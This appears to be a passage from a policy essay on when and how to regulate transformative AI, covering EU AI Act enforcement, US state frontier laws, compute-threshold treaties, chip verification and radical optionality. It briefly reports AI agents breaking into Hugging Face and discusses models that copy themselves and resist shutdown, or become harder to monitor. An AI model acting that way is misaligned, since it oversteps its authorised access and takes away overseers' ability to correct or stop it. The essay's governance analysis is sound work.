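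The Omnibus took just over eight months, a fifth of the time the original Act took. It was a much smaller law, and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to finish. It also tightened the Act by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had opened an investigation under another EU law into such images made with Grok, xAI's model. The ban will take effect within eleven months of the start of that investigation, which suggests that Europe can act fairly quickly when the harm is plain and a suitable bill is already in progress.

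### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet punish companies for breaching them. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the attack with silence (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

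Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These risks are much closer to the dangers of transformative AI than anything in the high-risk rules.

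The office started quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions were about security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

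*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, civil society groups and researchers urged it to use the rest of its powers, up to removing a model from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

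The office's limited capacity is a serious problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few weeks. After four months, it is too early to call enforcement a failure, because a careful case against a large company usually takes years. But if transformative AI arrives in 2027, such a case may not finish in time.

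### What would be in force when AI arrives

| Arrival at the end of | In force | Not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Bans, labelling rules, general-purpose duties; high-risk duties for listed uses, for four weeks | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2029 | All of the above and the high-risk duties for products | Duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities, due by August 2030 |
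| 2035 | Every duty in the present text, unless legislators have changed it | None |

Some older high-risk systems would still be exempt in 2035. If a company put a system on the market before the duties began and has not significantly changed its design since, the duties do not apply unless the system is meant for public authorities. Makers of general-purpose models have no such lasting exemption, and those whose models were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

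The postponement matters less for transformative AI than it may seem, because the high-risk duties mainly concern faults in particular uses, such as a hiring program that discriminates against women or a medical device that fails in unusual conditions. These are important problems, but solving all of them would do little to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control. The duties that address loss of control are already in force, so the Omnibus did little to weaken protection against that risk, even if transformative AI arrives in 2027.

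The general-purpose rules also have a gap. The Act's amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. A developer could train a superhuman AI researcher, use it only in its own laboratory and argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission might dispute this, and it is already asking about incidents that began in tests. But the most dangerous stage of automated AI research could take place inside such a laboratory, where the Act's authority is weakest, and probably in California, where EU inspectors have no right of entry.

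The Act also does not require a company to get the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model. It offers little protection against mass unemployment or against a small group holding power through AI, and no help to European workers who lose their jobs to AI systems that comply with it.

### Faster laws in American states

American states have passed laws on the most advanced models in much less time.

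| Law | Introduced | Signed | In effect | Time from introduction to effect | First compulsory outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | None |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | No date in the Act |

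Illinois has a frontier law too, SB 315.

The state laws are quicker partly because they require less. California's mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. It covers only a few companies and does not depend on standards bodies or 27 national governments acting first. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. California's 2026 laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

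The count also makes California look faster than it was. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stronger bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. If we count from February 2024, the state took almost two years to put its first frontier AI law into effect, still less than half as long as the EU took.

California's law covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU's may not. Developers must regularly send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. This is only a duty to report, but it would apply to an AI system that does research inside the company and is never released.

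Of the two invented forecasters from the first section, the difference in speed matters more to Forecaster A. Suppose legislators introduce a new law in January 2027. At California's pace, it takes effect a year later, and A gives it a 60% chance of being in time. At the pace of the EU's general-purpose duties, it takes effect in April 2031, and A's estimate falls to about 30%. Forecaster B's estimate falls only from 95% to about 84%, so B can reasonably accept the longer wait if it produces a better law.

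### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find it hard to choose the right moment for a law. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive. City planners in 1910 could have laid out suburbs that needed few cars, but hardly anyone foresaw the traffic. By 1970, planners understood the problem well, but millions of people could get to work only by car.

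The AI Act ran into both halves of the dilemma within three years. In 2021 the Commission knew too little, and drafted a law for systems with a single purpose. By November 2023 it was clear what the draft had missed, but governments now had companies to protect. One of them, Mistral, was only seven months old, but its interests helped bring the talks close to collapse.

But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* that Europe "anticipated this development", and she calls the Act durable. Her account is fair for the Act as adopted in 2024, but it overstates how much the 2021 draft anticipated.

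Critics of early legislation can cite that draft as evidence that a hasty law regulates the wrong thing. The Centre for Future Generations raised a similar worry about the final Act. Companies and officials have since spent years preparing for high-risk categories that the Commission designed before ChatGPT was released. If AI agents soon do most office work, a list of separate uses may look outdated.

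Defenders can reply that the Act allows for its own revision. The code of practice can change without a new law, and the Omnibus removed the need for the Commission to approve the code by a formal legal act. The Commission can also amend certain details itself through "delegated acts", including the criteria that identify models with systemic risk, one of which is a compute threshold. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

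This reply is persuasive about details. A delegated act takes perhaps a year, including drafting and consultation, so the EU could adjust a threshold several times before 2035, and possibly once before the end of 2027. But delegated acts can change only "non-essential elements" of a law. Extending the Act to models that never reach the market would almost certainly need a new vote of Parliament and the Council. The Omnibus shows that such a vote can take as little as eight months, but also that legislators may use it to postpone duties. Companies may also decline to sign the code. Meta has not signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

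### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European specialists on whether regulation could keep up with AI. It used a "Policy Delphi", in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds to bring out their disagreements and the reasons for them. Most other Delphi surveys aim for agreement.

The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. Most were academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers, and only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. They rated statements from 1 to 5 for likelihood and desirability, and explained their answers in writing. The second round asked about specific policies. Unlike a conventional Delphi, it did not return the full first-round results to the experts for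 them to reconsider.

Eighteen of 22 experts on the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. None thought it unlikely. Only 9% expected governments or others to severely restrict larger and more capable models in the next few years. About a third thought the Act's approach, which sorts AI uses by risk, would remain suitable as general-purpose systems improved, a quarter thought it wouldn't, and the rest were neutral.

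Their comments show they had met the dilemma in practice. One noted that the Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature. Another rejected the idea that law always lags behind technology, arguing that laws express a society's values and that new technologies have to adapt to them. This argument works well for laws against discrimination, which apply to a hiring program as well as to a manager, but it is less convincing for rules on containing a dangerous model, because officials need to know how the model behaves.

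Asked what would keep the Act useful as AI changed, 15 of 18 experts rated money and staff for enforcement as important or very important. Fourteen said the same of updating the law through delegated acts and similar measures. Fewer chose a definition of AI that avoids naming particular technologies, which lawyers often recommend to prevent a law from becoming outdated. Four fifths of the experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on standards and codes of practice for self-regulation, although these are among the Act's main ways of adapting.

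The panel was small, and a group with more people from AI companies might have had less faith in regulation. Its view that governments will fall behind is also an opinion. But after the panel gave it, the standards were late, governments missed their deadline for naming authorities, and the AI Office began enforcement with 36 evaluators, so the panel's emphasis on resources looks sound. Hiring more evaluators is one of the quicker improvements available, since the Commission could do it in months without amending the law.

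## Limits on computing power: a measure that may stop working

The EU can amend the AI Act as AI changes, but amendments can't make a rule work once it is no longer feasible. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could reach that point. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Nobody could enforce the limit if developers learned to train equally capable models on a handful of chips.

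Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose this option. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if built soon. The paper recommends cheaper steps that would let governments halt AI development later, rather than an immediate halt. MIRI has produced much of the detailed work on enforcing a halt, so many of the estimates come from people who want one.

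### The regime Barnett wants to keep possible

Barnett bases his model of a halt on a draft treaty he helped to write, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need none.

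This limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them extensively. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times as high, at 10²⁵, and developers whose models pass it only take on extra duties.

The treaty also regulates chips, because nobody could check the limit otherwise. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. A hundred thousand H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

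Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is practical because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

The most controversial part is a ban on certain research, such as work that makes general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is unavoidable, because better methods would let developers achieve more with the computing operations they are still allowed. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could track them through interviews and protect those who report violations.

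The United States and China would run the regime together, and each would have a veto and inspect the other. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### Why use is harder to control than training

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but its owner can then run a copy on a few. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch a limited number of large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. To prevent the use of a trained model, it would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy, and there are far more of those.

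Deleting the model would also be very hard. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training creates many copies on different chips and saves the model at many stages. A government could delete every copy it knew about and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

He therefore wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He uses the term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. An AI system that automates AI research would qualify even if it never harmed anyone directly. It could also find more efficient training methods simply by running, so a limit on training alone would no longer contain the danger.

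This breadth makes it hard to tell whether the point has already passed. METR reported in November that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but whether that help is "substantial" in Barnett's sense is a matter of judgement. He accepts that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. A sceptic could rightly say that the same uncertainty would justify acting at almost any time, but this is a stronger objection to an immediate halt than to the inexpensive preparations he proposes.

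### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder, in four groups. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Developments | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new ones; somebody defeats the monitoring | None |
| Value of the training limit | Training spreads across small sites; algorithms improve; new methods need less training; research restrictions fail | Improved algorithms; new methods |
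| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can survive on its own | All three |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules; power shifts between countries | None |

A published algorithm is almost impossible to withdraw because people cannot unlearn it, and a released model is just as hard to recall. A RAND study considered disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to stop a dangerous model that can copy itself and resist shutdown. Barnett doubts that even this would work, because some data centres have shielding.

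None of the five is political, although the usual objection to a treaty is that governments don't want one. Barnett rates corporate influence, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement as reversible. A frightening incident or an election could change a government's mind, but neither would make training expensive again. His ratings are one researcher's judgement and don't include probabilities, and the reversible conditions could still take a long time to change. Still, the ratings are a good reason to work on the technical conditions before the political ones are favourable.

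The developments also reinforce one another. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These chips are scattered around the country, so they cannot easily be used together for one large training run. If better methods let distant clusters work together, or reduce the number of chips a run needs, they become a much bigger problem. Inspectors would then have to search smaller and more sensitive sites, which would make states more likely to refuse them entry.

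### How a threshold erodes

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose that a capability takes *C* operations to train today, the legal limit is *K*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ operations. It reaches the limit when

*C*/*g*ᵗ = *K*.

Rearranging gives *g*ᵗ = *C*/*K*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

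*t* = ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(*g*).

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today needs 100 times the proposed limit of 10²⁴. The table shows how long the number of operations needed would take to fall to that limit, and then to 10²², below which the treaty requires no approval.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Years until it takes 10²⁴ operations | Years until it takes 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
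| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the first date, the outright ban no longer covers the capability. Inspectors could still refuse permission at registered sites, but a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could train the model in two years. By the second date, the same cluster would need only a week.

The agency in charge could lower the limit as methods improve. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes an international agency with this power, and under the draft treaty the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days in an emergency. A tenfold reduction offsets 2.1 years of progress if efficiency triples each year, but only about seven months if it improves by a factor of 60 a year. Each reduction also covers more harmless projects. To enforce a lower limit, inspectors would have to find smaller hidden clusters,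 which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

The formula assumes that efficiency improves steadily and equally for every capability, and that anyone tempted to cheat knows the best methods. Real progress is less regular. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. The formula also leaves out the capability developers gain by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Most importantly, nobody knows *C* for a capability that no model yet has.

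Barnett reports estimates of *g* ranging from 3 to 60. The draft treaty uses 3, from a 2024 study of past trends by Ho and colleagues. Researchers probably disagree partly because they count different things as efficiency. Better data and better methods for the final stages of training also reduce the computation needed, so a study that includes them should find faster progress than one that covers only the main training algorithm. If *g* is 3, governments that began work now would have about one presidential term before the ban stopped covering the capability in the example, but little more than a year if *g* is 60.

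If AI doubled the pace of research into efficiency, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the limit would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2. If restrictions on research halved the pace, the limit would last 8.4 years. Without those restrictions, governments would have to make the limit 100 times stricter to gain the same 4.2 extra years. This explains why Barnett includes research restrictions in the regime despite their unpopularity.

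### How long it takes to build the checks

The limit also needs inspectors and monitoring equipment, and some of the equipment does not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. Physical inspections are the main exception, since inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in.

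| Measure | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspecting known data centres | Immediate, once governments agree |
| Registering clusters of more than 10,000 H100s | 1 day after the treaty takes effect |
| Registering clusters of more than 1,000 | 10 days |
| Registering clusters of more than 100 | 100 days |
| Registering all clusters of more than 16 | 2 years |
| Designing and testing one monitoring device for existing chips | Less than 2 years |
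| Developing secure monitoring inside the chips | 2 to 5 years |
| Adding it to existing chips | A further 1 to 2 years |

The registration times in Scher and colleagues' plan look optimistic. Governments could register the largest clusters in a day only if they had already found them, and the plan assumes they would be tracking every cluster of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty took effect. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to register everything, but the plan allows two years for the smallest clusters. But most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large facilities, so inspectors could cover most of it early.

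Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. One solution is for a data centre to record every job its chips perform and for inspectors to rerun a sample to check the records. The centre has complied if the records are accurate and the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run. The inspectors must rerun the jobs on a computer that both countries trust, because the jobs may contain commercial or military secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider such a computer very difficult to arrange.

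A simpler method restricts the connections between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and allow only a small amount of data to pass between groups. The chips could then run existing models efficiently but could not be combined for a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to be present to ensure nobody removed the restriction.

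Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, because it could report from a distance. Scher and colleagues estimate that a system able to resist secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years, a figure they take from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others. They kept the full estimate because, as of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that report. If a serious programme began in January 2027, existing chips could have secure monitoring sometime between early 2030 and early 2034. Forecaster A, who expects transformative AI soon, gives the programme a 35% chance of finishing in time if it takes until early 2030, and 19% if it takes until early 2034. Forecaster B gives 88% and 74%.

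Researchers outside MIRI are also fairly hopeful about the technology. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, countries that made a serious effort could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, even on pessimistic assumptions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including checks inside the chips, external devices that monitor network traffic, and protection for whistleblowers. Several layers are useful because a country that gets around one check may still be caught by another.

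Inspections could therefore cover the early years while engineers develop better equipment. But they need more political trust than remote monitoring does, because foreign inspectors would have to go inside the data centres. The United States and China could discuss this in the dialogue they announced in September 2026, but neither has offered the other access.

### From the Baruch Plan to the non-proliferation treaty

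Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for controlling a dangerous technology by controlling its ingredients. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted it to do so first, and the plan failed.

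| Step | Year | Years since the Baruch Plan | States that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | 0 | 1 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency founded | 1957 | 11 | 3 |
| Non-proliferation treaty opened for signature | 1968 | 22 | 5 |
| Treaty took effect | 1970 | 24 | 5 |

Most of the delay was political, so the dates do not show how fast governments could move if they agreed. But a terrible demonstration of a weapon's power, followed within a year by a detailed proposal, was not enough to produce agreement, and AI has had no comparable demonstration.

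Nuclear controls were still useful when they arrived because making a bomb had not become much easier in the meantime. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, and no design will reduce that to a few grams. No one has identified a similar physical minimum for the computation needed to train an AI system to a given capability. If training became three times as efficient every year for 22 years, the computation required would fall by a factor of about 30 billion. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a treaty on training computation cannot wait as long as the nuclear treaty did.

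The nuclear treaty could also tolerate some failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it, but it probably still kept other states from doing so. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so their treaty would have to work everywhere. Even if they exaggerate the danger, a model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because many countries have uranium but very few can make advanced chips. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate any treaty with China. There is a helpful nuclear precedent, since Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty but accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

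Arms control also offers a precedent for starting sooner. In 1963 the nuclear powers that signed the partial test ban left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with the largest data centres, but countries would then have time to hide smaller ones.

### What early controls might cost

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the ability to halt AI on demand an "off switch". They admit that an off switch would be difficult to build, would not be a complete strategy and would delay the benefits of AI if used.

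The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports building the ability to slow AI down but worries that many international schemes would concentrate power. (He works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.) Under the draft treaty, for example, two governments would decide which AI systems the rest of the world could train, and officials would track both chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold unrivalled power. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance all that time to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

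Slowing down could also help authoritarian rivals. Carlsmith takes this seriously but doubts that a country must race whatever its rival does. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may far outweigh the benefit of winning. Each country would hold back as long as it believed the other would, so reliable inspections would be valuable. However, the argument depends on both leaders believing in the danger, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that he sees the risks very differently.

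If safe superintelligence would cure diseases, delaying it also means that more people die. Carlsmith puts the ordinary risk of death at about 0.75% a year for each person, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at perhaps 0.1%. He estimates that, even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He finds it easy to believe that a year of delay would achieve this in the first few years, while researchers are solving the easier problems, but harder to believe that this would continue for decades.

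These objections apply less strongly to the preparations Barnett recommends. He wants governments to require secure location tracking in new AI chips, make companies report what their models can do, and pay for research into monitoring. He also suggests limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. Renting would keep the chips in large, visible data centres, but it would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few cloud companies, even if nobody ever orders a halt.

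Early controls could also speed up rival chip industries. Toby Ord warns that American export controls may do this in China. Mandatory tracking could have a similar effect, because a foreign government that distrusts Washington may prefer an untracked Chinese chip. If enough buyers switched, the policy would weaken the concentrated supply chain on which the whole regime depends. Barnett would also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, which is harder to replace than chips, and he notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. These restrictions may slow a rival for years, but they also give it a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry. An agreement to put the same tracking into American and Chinese chips would avoid much of the problem, but it would need the cooperation that the controls are supposed to prepare for.

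### Why a late arrival date can make the limit harder

Extra time helps with most safeguards, but a limit on training computation can stop working while governments wait. Suppose that the limit takes effect in January 2029 and that training efficiency triples every year from January 2027. A capability that requires 100 times the limit in January 2027 would then be trainable within it by March 2031. The table shows when each forecaster expects transformative AI to arrive if nobody restrains its development.

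| Arrival | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit takes effect | 55% | 8% |
| While the limit covers the capability | 15% | 8% |
| After March 2031 | 30% | 84% |

A mainly worries that the limit will come too late. B thinks it will most likely have expired by the time it is needed. B could lower the limit repeatedly or slow the research that erodes it, but would have to keep doing so for many years. During that time, more countries would acquire chips, businesses would come to rely on better AI, and the companies selling it would have more money for lobbying.

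The table exaggerates B's problem in one respect. AI may arrive late because it needs far more computation than developers can afford today. If the dangerous capability takes 10³⁰ operations instead of 10²⁶, the requirement would take 12.6 years to fall to the limit at a yearly gain of 3, or six years at a gain of 10, so the limit would last longer. But if AI arrives late because researchers are missing an important idea, that idea might allow training with very little computation, and the limit could fail almost without warning. Forecasters who expect a late date should therefore explain why, because the reason matters as much to this measure as the date.

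A later arrival also gives governments time to replace today's chips. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. If every new chip carried secure tracking from 2030, most of the chips in use by 2035 would have it, and many of the H100s that smugglers have taken into China would be obsolete or broken. Governments would still have to develop the tracking by 2030. If that takes two to five years, as estimated, they would need to start by 2028 at the latest, and preferably in 2025.

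## Radical optionality: policy that does not depend on a date

A limit on training computation can arrive too late or expire too early, so anyone who designs one has to guess when transformative AI will come. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a strategy that would not require governments to guess. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build up the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well at short notice. They admit that keeping options open is a moderate idea, but their version is radical because they want governments to spend almost unlimited money and effort on it.

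The published essay makes four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

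A web preview of the essay by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, especially with sensible rules. The published list omits it, but the advice to hold off on heavy rules depends on something like it, because someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could accept the other four assumptions and still want a ban today.

The ten-year assumption is easy to accept. Even Forecaster B, who expects a late date, gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2034. In a July article, Bullock (2026) extended the period to fifteen years and addressed the argument to anyone who sees even a small chance of transformative AI arriving in that time.

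### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock would first have companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive material, such as test results and security measures, to a federal agency in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting was working, auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

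Employees could also warn the government. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even if the company had broken no law. For example, it would probably have been legal for a company to release a model as good at finding security flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

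Officials also have to understand what they receive. Winter and Bullock propose raising pay, speeding up hiring and creating a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. They would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American agency that tests models, a permanent basis in law and a larger budget than its current one, which is roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. Under their proposal, the government would also write security standards for AI developers and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

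Proponents of radical optionality want rules that officials can change quickly. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, one of the best systems of its time. Changing a threshold set in statute would have taken a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner. Legislators can also pass "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

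For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, Congress might have taken a long time to correct the mistake, since it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

### The case against the market and against precaution

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would leave AI mostly to the market, existing laws and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping reactors from replacing polluting power stations. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will eventually step in, and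 an unprepared government is likely to be harsh or clumsy. Companies therefore have their own reasons to want competent regulators.

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Some scholars argue that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it. They also doubt that governments can write good rules in advance. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

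Nobody can yet weigh the benefits against the risks, so they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That record is weak evidence about a technology that could end people's ability to correct their mistakes, because humanity survived every technology in it.

Their political argument is better. They say people who want a ban on frontier development should also support the modest measures, because a ban has no realistic chance in the near future, while California and New York have already passed transparency laws. But campaigners have limited time, and those who expect an early date, as Forecaster A does, may not want to spend 2027 on reporting rules.

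### Which policies depend on the date

RAND's 2026 report sorts policies by how much they depend on the arrival date. Sarma and colleagues call some investments robust because they would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody has tried yet. Their examples are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only if transformative AI arrives early, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, or late, such as waiting to see what happens to workers. Governments may still adopt such policies, but they should state what they are assuming about the date and revisit that assumption as evidence comes in.

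Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar distinction a year earlier. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) wrote that he had so far advocated only "no regret" measures. These included outside evaluation of models, better monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case these measures would "almost certainly not" be enough.

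Stronger measures would be worthwhile if transformative AI arrived early, but people would probably regret them if it didn't. Clark gave three examples: security strict enough to make working in a lab unpleasant, mandatory third-party testing before a model's release, and loud public warnings about specific misuses.

Clark calls compulsory testing "extremely costly", while the preview of *Radical Optionality* lists mandatory government testing among measures that would barely burden companies. These may be different kinds of test. Giving officials two weeks' access to a finished model is a small burden on a company, but a rule that it cannot release the model without their approval could delay it for months. Clark favours improving security whenever transformative AI arrives, as do Winter and Bullock, but the completely isolated networks in RAND's highest security level would be a great nuisance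 if nobody needed them for twenty years. So as governments make a policy stricter, it can go from being worthwhile on any date to being worthwhile only if transformative AI arrives early.

*Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 forum post, takes the preference for robust policies further by arguing that a project is probably too fragile to be worth starting if every small change in the forecast matters to it. This is sensible advice for choosing between similar projects. As a general rule, though, it would exclude most limits on training computation, which depend heavily on the date but may be the only way to prevent a dangerous model from being built.

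### Two ways to be wrong

Governments might act early and find that transformative AI arrives later than they expected, or wait and find that it arrives sooner. The table shows what each error would mean for Clark's three examples and for the spending on staff that Winter and Bullock discuss.

| Measure | Cost of acting if AI comes late | Cost of waiting if AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Very strict security | Slower research, and companies that later abandon the restrictions | Stolen models, or models that escape |
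| Compulsory testing | Delayed products and a political backlash | Dangerous models that nobody outside has checked |
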